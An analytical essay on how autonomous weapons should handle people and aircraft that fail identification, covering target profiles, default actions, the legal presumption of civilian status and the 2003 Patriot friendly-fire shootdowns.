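# How autonomous weapons should treat people who fail identification

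## Identification schemes and the people who fall outside them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Suppose one stands beside a forest trail at dusk, and someone walks toward it carrying something long. The weapon's radio sends a coded signal and gets no reply. A loudspeaker orders the walker to stop, but the walker keeps coming. The walker could be an enemy soldier with a rifle, a friendly soldier with a dead radio, or a deaf villager bringing home a length of pipe. Whoever set up the weapon had to decide beforehand what it would do, without knowing which of them would come.

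*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes about forty imaginary operations for governments to use in debating lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In one of them, sensors in a forest detect a group on a narrow trail as daylight fades, carrying elongated objects that can't be identified at that distance. A few villagers live in the area and move about at irregular times. The link to headquarters is intermittent, and the orders allow attack only on positively identified enemy soldiers. The scenario includes no loudspeaker or coded question for challenging the group. The compendium lists questions for anyone who would send an autonomous weapon there: what will it do when its sensors degrade, can it suspend or abort an attack while the link is down, and what guards against false positives? It doesn't answer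 them, because it leaves the legal conclusions to states.

### What the weapon has to go on

The definition above follows the wording of the US Department of Defense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because many states and campaign groups use something similar. It doesn't require intelligence, so a weapon can qualify whether it uses a spring or a neural network, as long as nobody intervenes between activation and attack. Britain's defence ministry once used a much stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

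International talks have favoured the broader definition. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The group's draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), specifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the treaty's 128 parties agreed on the basic elements of a definition that September. The point about parameters matters for the walker on the trail because human judgement about strangers enters such a weapon when people set its parameters in advance.

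An identification scheme is the set of signals, features and rules by which a force or a weapon distinguishes what it may attack from what it may not. Soldiers have long used passwords and uniforms for this purpose. An autonomous weapon's scheme relies on a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

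A target profile only approximates what its designers meant to hit. A 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36 centres on this problem and gives the example of a weapon that responds to engine heat. The commander wants to hit enemy armour, but every running engine in the area fits the profile. If the weapon has one shot, the chance that it hits a military target depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

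Cooperative identification schemes depend on the other party to answer a coded signal, stop or raise their hands. The standard military example is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The US military's ALSA Center (2002), which writes procedures for several services, called one such code the primary means of identifying friendly platforms, in a manual about situations that could hinder the code's use. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because strangers and friends with broken equipment are silent too.

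The alternative is to identify people by appearance or behaviour, such as shape, heat, sound or movement. This works on people who don't know a weapon is sorting them, but it fails where the enemy and everyone else look alike. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to target utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks could also trigger it. Many encounters combine the two methods. On the trail, the loudspeaker gives an order and the sensors then track how the walker moves.

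### Four ways to fall outside

Identification can fail because the signal is broken, as when battle damage disables the transponder of a plane flying home. The person may not know the protocol. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, but the ICRC reports that Canada and the United States treat it only as a sign of a wish to negotiate, so a soldier who waves one to surrender may be misunderstood. The person may be unable to comply, like an unconscious, wounded soldier who cannot raise a hand. Or the person may fit none of the categories the designers provided for, like the driver of an unmarked farm truck who carries casualties to hospital past a weapon designed to recognize only military trucks and ambulances with a red cross.

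A sensor may register all these cases the same way, as the absence of an expected reading, but they need different remedies. Maintenance and spare sets help the pilot. Training and publicity can spread a protocol, at least among people a force can reach before they encounter the weapon. None of these measures helps the unconscious soldier, whom the weapon would have to recognise as helpless without any signal. The ICRC doubts that a generalised profile can do this, since wounded people may also gesture incoherently from pain or move toward the enemy line to get treatment.

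The farm truck is the most awkward of the four cases, because no equipment has failed and the driver has made no mistake. A designer can add a category for unmarked vehicles carrying casualties, but something else that nobody listed will then turn up.

### What the weapon does next

A weapon's default action is what it does when identification gives no clear answer. There are six main possibilities, and each has a price.

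| Default action | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Engage | Kills or injures people whom the scheme failed to cover |
| Hold fire | Lets an unrecognised enemy pass, or shoot first |
| Warn | Gives away the weapon's position, and helps only those who notice and understand |
| Keep watching | Uses up time while the person comes closer or gets away |
| Ask a human | Needs a working link and an operator who is free to look |
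| Shut down | Leaves the post undefended against everyone |

A warning is itself a form of cooperative identification, even if it seems gentler. The deaf villager who had no radio to answer the coded question cannot hear the loudspeaker either, so the warning adds a second failure and makes the villager look more hostile. In a scenario about guarding a road that civilians still use, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon can deliver a warning and, as a harder question, what data it would use to judge whether a warning is feasible. Watching for longer also has a limit, because in the forest scenario the delay may let a hostile group slip through toward the front.

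A weapon needs a data link to ask a human for a decision, and autonomy was often meant to remove that need. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives an example in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could travel up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything there that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. Work thinks a data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but would have added expense and created new weaknesses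 for an enemy to exploit.

For some weapons, even a perfect link to a human operator would be of little use. Work describes a dispenser that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each submunition selects its own vehicle and attacks within seconds of release, so human approval of every strike would take 40 operators.

Holding fire and shutting down can also be exploited, because an enemy who learns what reliably triggers them has a reason to fake it. Article 36 raises this concern about the red cross and red crescent. If fighters knew that the emblems automatically stopped certain weapons, this might damage the standing of the emblems and the safety of the medics who rely on them.

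### Two errors that pull against each other

A wrongful engagement is an attack on someone the weapon should have left alone, whether a civilian, a surrendering fighter or a member of friendly forces. A missed engagement is a failure to attack a lawful target. Reducing one usually increases the other, because some lawful targets and some protected people produce similar sensor readings. For example, some enemy soldiers and villagers look alike at dusk. A stricter target profile spares more of the villagers but lets more of the soldiers through, and a looser one does the reverse. Article 36 describes the same tension in weapon design generally: a very narrow profile may miss a real target whose signature is slightly off, while a crude one is more likely to strike something else.

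Only better information, such as from a sharper sensor or a second look in daylight, can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it makes the two groups easier to tell apart. With the same information, changing how confident the weapon must be before it fires reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Human soldiers face the same problem. Work, in the CNAS paper, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to improve identification, particularly in air defence and air combat. This forecast is more plausible for aircraft, which come in a limited number of types, than for people on a trail.

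What the weapon must establish before it fires matters at least as much. One scheme attacks only what it positively identifies as hostile, while another attacks anything it cannot identify as friendly. The two would give identical results with perfect information, but when the weapon cannot tell whether someone is hostile or friendly, the first scheme spares that person and the second attacks.

In a hypothetical month, 100 people pass along the trail: 85 villagers, 5 enemy soldiers and 10 friendly soldiers, one of whom has a dead transponder. A weapon that fires on everyone who fails to answer the coded question hits all 5 enemies, but also the 85 villagers and the friendly soldier with the dead transponder. If the weapon instead fires only on people its sensors identify as enemy soldiers, and the sensors correctly identify 3 of the 5 enemies but misidentify one villager, two enemies get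 through and wrongful engagements fall from 86 to 1.

The villagers account for most of that difference. Without them, firing on everyone who doesn't respond would hit all 5 enemies and 1 friend, which some commanders might accept. Attacking anything not known to be a friend is therefore more dangerous in populated areas than where civilians are rare.

American designers have been careful about identification. Autonomous weapons like those Work describes compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only if they find a match. One of them, a deep-water mine called CAPTOR that the US Navy fielded in 1979, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. It also lay where there were no civilians, and friendly submarines knew which waters to avoid. The law also favors positive identification, since it presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

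A possible compromise is to give the weapon a list of exemptions, so that it attacks whatever fits the target profile unless it also detects, say, an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this shifts the burden onto civilians, who must display the right signature to be safe, even though the law requires an attacker to assume that people are civilians until there is evidence otherwise.

The objection is strongest when the target profile is broad. If the profile stays narrow, a working exemption can only spare people the weapon would otherwise have hit. Article 36 itself accepts that it might be manageable for a ship's missile defence to stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The problem arises when commanders trust the exemptions and use the weapon in places where they would not have used it before. As a safeguard, Article 36 suggests that commanders estimate the harm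 to civilians as if the exemptions did not work.

### The weapon that identifies nobody

Anti-personnel mines are the extreme case because they don't identify anyone. Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous weapons under the standard definition, and the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, though the US directive on autonomy in weapons excludes them. According to Article 36, a common target profile for a mine is any weight above about 10 kilograms pressing on a spring, which includes nearly everyone who can walk and many animals. Friendly forces and civilians have no way to identify themselves to the mine, so there is no identification to fail, and the mine's only default action is to explode.

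If a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, people have to keep civilians away from it by other means. For certain landmines, the CCW requires a marked perimeter monitored by military personnel, with fencing or other means to keep civilians out. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon in their forest scenario could serve the same purpose as a properly demarcated minefield.

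A fence is a cooperative scheme too, because it works only if people see it, understand it and have another way round. Villagers who need the trail to reach their fields may have no other route. Fences also fall down and monitors sometimes flee, while the mines remain active. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty replaced this approach with an outright ban on anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC draws on that precedent in calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would cover the walker on the trail, but not people inside a truck or aircraft that a weapon mistakes for a military one.

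## The rule that a person in doubt counts as a civilian

Under the law of war, if there is doubt about whether someone like the walker on the trail is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". This rule is in Article 50(1) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I that governs wars between states. The article defines civilians as everyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces or to a few related groups, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader.

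Article 52(3) contains a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that the enemy is not. Both rules could apply to an unmarked farm truck carrying casualties, since the rule on people covers the driver and Article 52(3) arguably covers the truck.

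The ICRC's standard guide to the treaty, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, 1987), explains that the presumption concerns people who have committed no hostile act but whose status looks doubtful in the circumstances. Until soldiers know more, they should treat these people as civilians and so should not attack them. The presumption is therefore provisional, and of the six default actions open to a weapon, it rules out only engaging.

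### Whom the presumption leaves out

The presumption doesn't help people whom soldiers have already identified as enemy combatants. Soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants at any time, whether they are advancing, retreating or standing still, as Dinstein writes in *Distinction and Loss of Civilian Protection in International Armed Conflicts*. Exceptions include ceasefires and neutral territory. A separate rule, Article 41, protects combatants who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

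The presumption of civilian status doesn't cover a force's own troops. A friendly soldier is not a civilian, and Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence against the adversary, so its targeting rules barely apply to fire on one's own side. The presumption can still protect friendly soldiers incidentally. On a trail that villagers use, a weapon that holds fire whenever someone might be a civilian will also spare a friendly soldier who can't be identified because his radio is dead.

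Article 50(1) protects friendly forces only when they might be civilians. If everyone knows that the civilians have left, or if an unidentified object is plainly a tank, the only open question is whether the target is friendly or hostile. The article does not cover that question, so a weapon could comply with it fully and still be dangerous to its own side.

### How much doubt is enough

Article 50(1) mentions "doubt" without any qualifier. Read literally, it would forbid an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt, and soldiers looking at a distant figure nearly always have some. Most governments and lawyers who have considered the matter therefore think the rule applies only above some threshold of doubt, but they disagree about where that threshold lies.

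Britain stated its own interpretation of the rule when it ratified the treaty in January 1998. According to *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), the presumption applies only to "substantial doubt still remaining" after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them from all sources. Britain also holds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or "to preserve his military situation". France made a similar declaration about the safety of its troops when it joined in 2001.

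The British statement assumes that a commander gathers information, weighs it and then considers whether doubt remains. With an autonomous weapon, the commander does this before activation, perhaps hours before anyone comes up the trail. The only new information about the walker comes from the weapon's sensors. The commander might have had no substantial doubt that enemy soldiers were using the trail, but known nothing about this particular person.

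The allowance for the safety of troops also matters less when the weapon stands alone, because holding fire then risks equipment instead of soldiers. It matters more when the weapon is guarding a camp full of people.

Courts assess doubt about a victim's status after the attack. The main judgment is *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), from the United Nations tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege, and the tribunal convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. In a summary of the legal test, the ICTY explains that if a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An attacker can be guilty through recklessness but not through mere negligence.

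The Galić test is more forgiving than the treaty rule because its purpose is to decide whom to punish. Suppose a sniper reasonably believes that a figure is probably a soldier, but has real doubts. On a strict reading of Article 50(1), the sniper should hold fire. If the sniper shoots and the victim turns out to be a civilian, the sniper could still be acquitted under the Galić test. Designers who built a weapon to that test would be using the threshold for criminal conviction, which is lower than the standard the treaty sets.

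A weapon also has no beliefs, so a court would have to apply the test to the people who configured and activated it. Someone who knew that villagers used the trail and still set a weapon to fire on everyone who failed to answer a coded signal might well count as reckless.

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, and Michael Schauss argued in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that attackers may lawfully act despite some doubt. They argued that the amount of doubt allowed depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. A post in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, quotes them as saying that a stricter rule "would fly in the face of state practice".

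In a 2012 article, Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, used American law on searches and arrests as a model. American police need more information to arrest people than to stop them briefly, and Corn thinks the amount a commander needs before attacking should likewise vary with the situation. The legal philosopher Adil Haque is more demanding in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012). He objects to settling the question by weighing military advantage against the risk to civilians, and argues that soldiers need a minimum level of certainty before they shoot.

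A sliding scale that requires less certainty for more valuable targets would appeal to a commander hunting a missile launcher, because many people could die if the launcher escapes. But the scale gives the least protection to people who resemble valuable targets. It also requires someone to judge, at the time of the attack, how valuable the target is and how much harm an error would do. An autonomous weapon would have to rely on values that people had entered in advance.

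None of the legal texts gives a numerical threshold. A human commander can apply the words "doubt", "substantial doubt" and "reasonable" without choosing a percentage. Software that compares a confidence score with a threshold needs a figure, so its designers have to choose one themselves.

### Custom, and wars inside one country

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, of which there were 175 by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined either. Whether the presumption binds those states depends on whether it is also customary law, which applies regardless of the treaties a country joins because states generally follow it and accept it as law.

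The judges in Galić held that the ban on attacking civilians is customary law in all armed conflicts, but the ban does not settle what soldiers must assume about someone who might be a civilian. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that a soldier in doubt has to assess carefully whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack", and can't automatically attack anyone who looks dubious. This standard is weaker than a presumption of civilian status, but it would still prohibit a weapon from firing at someone only because they did not identify themselves.

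Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty that covers internal wars, has no clause on doubt. The ICRC's glossary entry *Civilian person* includes the presumption in its definition for international conflicts but not in its definition for internal conflicts.

This is difficult partly because rebel groups have no official membership that an outsider can check. The Reiss Center on Law and Security explains that states have to infer membership from what people do for the group, and that members often live among civilians without uniforms. Doubt is therefore most common in the wars that the written rule does not cover.

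Additional Protocol II, which covers internal conflicts, doesn't include the presumption, so judges have sometimes relied on Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I. The Case Matrix Network, which collects international criminal law, lists one such ruling under attacks on civilians in internal conflicts. In Galić the judges didn't need to decide what kind of war it was, partly because the warring parties had agreed in May 1992 to protect civilians. These rulings support extending the presumption to internal wars, but they don't show that states accept it there as binding custom.

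### The Pentagon's revision of 2023

The United States has changed its position on the presumption. The June 2015 edition of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which guides American forces, stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" (quoted in the Lieber Institute's series). It also said that no rule prevented commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases.

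The Pentagon's lawyers also thought that, in practice, a presumption of civilian status could demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A Lieber Institute post quotes their conclusion that the presumption "likely would increase the risk of harm to the civilian population". The worry about hiding has some merit, since any rule that protects people who look like civilians rewards fighters for looking like them. But fighters benefit from blending in even without such a rule, because it makes them harder to find.

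In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed the text. Under section 5.4.3.2, as the Lieber Institute quotes it, commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The manual calls this presumption "the starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgement and gives the example of a person about whom there is no information suggesting a military role. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the same update added guidance on verifying targets.

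The American presumption still works differently from the treaty's. Under the manual, the attacker starts by presuming that a person is a civilian, and information can displace that presumption. Under Article 50(1), and more explicitly in Britain's reading of it, the presumption applies to the doubt that remains after the attacker has considered the information.

The two versions give the same result for a person about whom nothing is known, but they can differ when the evidence is mixed. Suppose someone approaches at dusk carrying a long object and ignores an order to stop. A commander could say that these facts "indicate" a soldier, while conceding that a villager carrying a pipe would look the same. The manual doesn't specify how strong the indication must be.

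Some American lawyers think the revision changed little. Michael Meier, a senior US Army adviser on the law of war, wrote that the new text "more accurately reflects U.S. practice", as the Lieber Institute reports. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the earlier edition had already all but stated the presumption. The analysis also notes that an Army legal deskbook had rejected a presumption for objects. The new manual therefore departs from earlier guidance at least on objects.

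The Department of Defense stressed in its announcement that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment. This assumes that a commander makes an assessment during the fighting. For an autonomous weapon, the nearest equivalent is the judgement of whoever approved its target profile. That person may have had months to think about it, so the need for speed is a poor excuse for a careless profile.

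How commanders apply a standard as open as "indicates" also depends heavily on the lawyers who advise them. Human Rights Watch reported in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. These changes weaken the advice and oversight that support the presumption, though its wording stays the same.

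### When the doubt is about conduct

Soldiers may know that someone is a civilian and still be unsure what that person is doing. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by shooting at soldiers. Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC brought together 40 to 50 experts to clarify what "direct part" means. They failed to agree, and in 2009 the ICRC published guidance on its own authority.

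The ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for an act to count as taking part in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected property. The harm must follow directly from the act. And the act must be intended to support one side of the conflict at the other's expense. If soldiers doubt whether a civilian is taking part, the ICRC wants them to presume that the civilian is still protected.

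Schmitt and William Boothby, who both attended the meetings, reject that presumption. Their objection is central to Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, who argue that presuming civilian status can protect machines better than it protects soldiers. Their paper concerns human soldiers who meet civilian robots, the reverse of a weapon that meets people. The argument runs as follows:

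1. Civilians can lose protection by taking part in hostilities, but objects cannot take part. Soldiers may attack an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.
2. When soldiers doubt whether a civilian object meets that test, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it doesn't.
3. When soldiers suspect a civilian of taking part, they need not presume anything. Whether the person is taking part is a question of fact. (This is the view of Schmitt and Boothby.)
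4. Future robots will be able to fight soldiers on their own initiative, much as a person might, while remaining objects in law.
5. Soldiers could therefore have to spare a robot in circumstances where they could shoot a person who was doing the same thing, and they would bear the extra danger.

Grimal and Pollard's main example is a robot that cares for an immobile patient in a city. A lawful attack on a nearby military base wrecks the patient's home, so the robot carries the patient outside. It detects approaching soldiers, classifies them as a threat to the patient's life and injures several. Because the robot is defending a patient, it is hard to show that it contributes to anyone's military action, so Grimal and Pollard think the soldiers would have to presume that it was a civilian object.

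They propose to judge a robot as a possible participant if it behaves like a person, even if it doesn't look like one. They would also drop the presumption of civilian status for any human or robot suspected of taking part.

The third premise is the weak point. Under the ICRC's reading, soldiers would give both the robot and the person the benefit of the doubt, so they would no longer treat the two unequally. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge this, but reply that the ICRC's approach still places too much risk on soldiers. Soldiers do bear more risk under this approach, as they generally do under the law of war. An enemy may bomb soldiers asleep in their barracks but not the empty school next door, and few people think schools should have less protection as a result.

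The robot example is also less troubling than it seems, because the robot has already injured several soldiers and there is little doubt that it is dangerous, whatever its motives. Soldiers under attack can defend themselves without first deciding whether the attacker is a military objective. The argument is more persuasive for a robot that secretly helps one side from a distance, since nobody would immediately need to defend themselves against it.

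Schmitt defends the third premise by arguing that anyone who asks whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities already knows that the person is a civilian, so there is no doubt about status for Article 50(1) to resolve. But on the trail, the force is unsure about status and conduct at the same time, because the walker might be a soldier, a villager helping the enemy or a villager going home. If the presumption covered only doubts about status, a force could avoid it by describing its doubt as one about conduct.

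Schmitt also thinks that resolving unclear cases against civilians protects them in the long run, because it encourages them to keep away from the fighting. Israel's Supreme Court endorsed this idea in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, citing an essay by Schmitt. He later cited the judgment, so the two are not fully independent authorities. In the same judgment, the court placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and called for careful verification in cases of doubt.

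The incentive works only for people who can leave. Grimal and Pollard concede that some civilians cannot, and villagers who need the trail to reach their fields are among them.

The argument about the risk to soldiers, like Britain's allowance for the safety of troops, carries less weight when an autonomous weapon stands alone.

### An armed shepherd and a running man

A shepherd might carry a rifle against wolves and thieves in a valley where enemy fighters carry the same kind of rifle. Under the 1987 commentary, soldiers should treat such a person, who has done nothing hostile, as a civilian until they learn more.

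A weapon with the target profile "person with rifle" would do badly in a valley where herders carry rifles, even with a flawless sensor. If 80 of the valley's 100 armed people are herders and 20 are fighters, 80% of the people the weapon selects will be civilians, even though it recognises every rifle correctly. If the herders had all left for the season, the same sensor reading would point strongly to a fighter. The degree of doubt depends on who else in the area carries a rifle, which can't be determined by examining the rifle more closely.

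With 80 herders in the valley, the doubt is substantial on any reading of the rule, including Britain's. The American wording should lead to the same result if the commander knows about the herders, because carrying a rifle is then very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. A commander who arrived yesterday may not know about them. Under the Galić test, that commander could avoid conviction if the ignorance was reasonable, but the shepherd could still be killed. This is a strong reason to find out who lives in an area before activating a weapon there.

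A shepherd may fire at a wolf to protect his sheep. A weapon's microphone picks up the gunshot, and its camera shows an armed person in a firing position. Under the ICRC's conditions, this is not direct participation in hostilities, because the shot isn't meant to help either side. The ICRC's guidance is that soldiers should judge this from what they can reasonably perceive, without guessing at private motives. A soldier who sees the sheep and the wolf will easily recognize what is happening, but a weapon will classify it correctly only if someone has given it a way to distinguish shooting at wolves from shooting at people.

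In the second case, a bomb has gone off beside a military convoy on a busy street, and a man is running away. He may have triggered it or may just be afraid. If one of 50 people nearby is the bomber, each has a 2% chance of being the culprit before anyone moves. If a bomber would run 90% of the time and a bystander 80% of the time, seeing the man run raises the chance that he is the bomber only to about 2.2%, because bystanders run almost as often as bombers. It would be stronger evidence if he had started running two seconds before the blast.

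A weapon trained to treat running away as suspicious would therefore be reacting to something with almost no value as evidence. The disagreement over conduct also matters here, because everyone on the street may be a civilian and the open question is whether this man took part in an attack. The ICRC would have soldiers presume that he did not. Schmitt and Boothby would treat it as a question of fact, but a 2.2% probability that he took part doesn't support an attack either. Their approach would lead to a different result at higher probabilities, for example if a witness had described a similar jacket.

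Under the ICRC's view of when civilians lose protection, a weapon that keeps watching for better evidence may get it only after the right to attack has lapsed. The ICRC holds that a civilian who takes part in hostilities only occasionally regains protection after each act, once he has returned from carrying it out. If the man did set off the bomb, he may be a lawful target while he runs but a protected civilian, and a matter for the police, once he is home, unless fighting is his continuing role in an armed group. Boothby considers this unrealistic and would let past attacks count against him for longer.

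## Friendly aircraft shot down when identification failed

The presumption of civilian status does not protect a military pilot flying home past friendly missile batteries. The pilot relies on IFF (identification friend or foe), and on what the people and software at the battery do when the aircraft does not answer an IFF signal. American missile crews killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and friendly forces have shot down at least five American jets since 2024.

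The Patriot missile system of 2003 came closest to being an autonomous weapon. A crew still controlled the launch, but software classified what the radar detected, and the Army had trained its crews to trust those classifications.

### How IFF works, and why silence proves little

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that draws on the British inquiry into one of the Iraq shootdowns, describes how IFF works. The exchange runs as follows:

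1. An interrogator at the missile battery sends a coded radio signal to the aircraft.
2. The aircraft's transponder replies with a code of its own, without any action by the pilot.
3. The interrogator checks the reply against the codes it holds.
4. If the codes match, the battery's display marks the aircraft as friendly.

IFF had five modes at the time, and coalition forces in Iraq used two of them. Mode 1 was an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, and Mode 4 was encrypted. Encryption makes a reply hard to fake, so a correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. By 2024 the US Navy was also using a newer mode, Mode 5.

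A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile because the exchange can fail at any step. The battery may not have loaded the right codes. The aircraft's transponder may have lost power, or the crew may have switched it off or loaded an old key. Part of the aircraft may block the signal. Even when a reply arrives, faulty software may fail to display it or match it with the right radar track. In all these cases, an operator sees much the same thing as with an enemy missile, which is unlikely to carry a friendly transponder.

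Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If IFF had failed on only 1% of those sorties, about 410 friendly flights would not have identified themselves.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were there to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They destroyed two aircraft even though, according to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft.

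Late on 22 March, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second descended, a nearby Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men aboard.

According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Patriot crew had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They were newly trained, but their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success may have made them more likely to believe the next warning.

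An RAF board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing. A ground check had found nothing wrong, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault, but that doesn't prove the unit received a reply. The board found no evidence that the transponder responded to any IFF query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and investigators later found that the cockpit might show no warning of certain power failures. The RAF had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

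The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. It also had no data link to other radars and hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the missing codes made a mistake more likely, but loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The missing data link probably mattered more, because information from other radars could have identified the Tornado even if its transponder wasn't working.

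Formally, this battery attacked only what it had positively identified as hostile, since the software had labelled the Tornado a missile. But the criteria for that label included the lack of an IFF reply as well as the flight path, so the scheme worked partly like one that attacks anything it cannot identify as a friend. The crew could not check the label independently, because their only other test was the same IFF query.

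The battery's default action was to engage, though nobody there had chosen that default. Engineers had written broad criteria so that the Patriot could recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Commanders had issued rules of engagement that let even an isolated battery fire in self-defence. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to spot a false alarm. The RAF board found no fault with the soldiers, but it in effect judged the target profile too broad, concluding that the criteria should have covered only the missiles known to be in the region.

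Other defaults were available, but each carried risks. The board found that if the crew had kept watching, the software might have reclassified the track. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, however, the delay could have let it destroy their radar and perhaps kill them. Switching off the radar can make such a missile miss, but it would have left the troops nearby without protection from ballistic missiles.

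The Tornado had followed the speed and altitude rules for approaching the base. The people who wrote those rules hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were, and the board suspected that the aircraft might otherwise have flown a different route. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete a successful IFF exchange after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The first recommendation is a much better test than the absence of a reported fault, because it requires an actual reply.

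### An F-16 fires on a Patriot, and a Patriot unit fires on an F/A-18

Two days later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the Patriot's software was designed to defend against. It damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, the Associated Press reported at the time. The AP dates the incident to Monday, 24 March, while FlightGlobal's later account gives 25 March.

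The F-16 pilot couldn't use IFF to identify the battery, because the system lets a battery query an aircraft but not the reverse. The Defense Science Board found that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site. When an unidentified radar locked on, the pilot's default was to attack it. It's unclear from the board's public summary whether the pilot chose this default or was following a standing rule.

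In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, described avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). He also described the "airborne highways" that the military had laid out to keep more than 1,000 aircraft a day from colliding. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit his F/A-18C near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier, killing him.

This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all made this mistake. Both batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre then ordered the battery that seemed to be its target to prepare to launch. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report on the military's findings, says the published summary describes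 violations of procedure but doesn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

A second battery's report adds little confirmation if both batteries apply the same classification rules to the same aircraft, because they are likely to make the same error. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a weak connection to headquarters, but in this case headquarters took part in the decision and still got it wrong. Asking a human is a useful default only if that person has information the weapon lacks.

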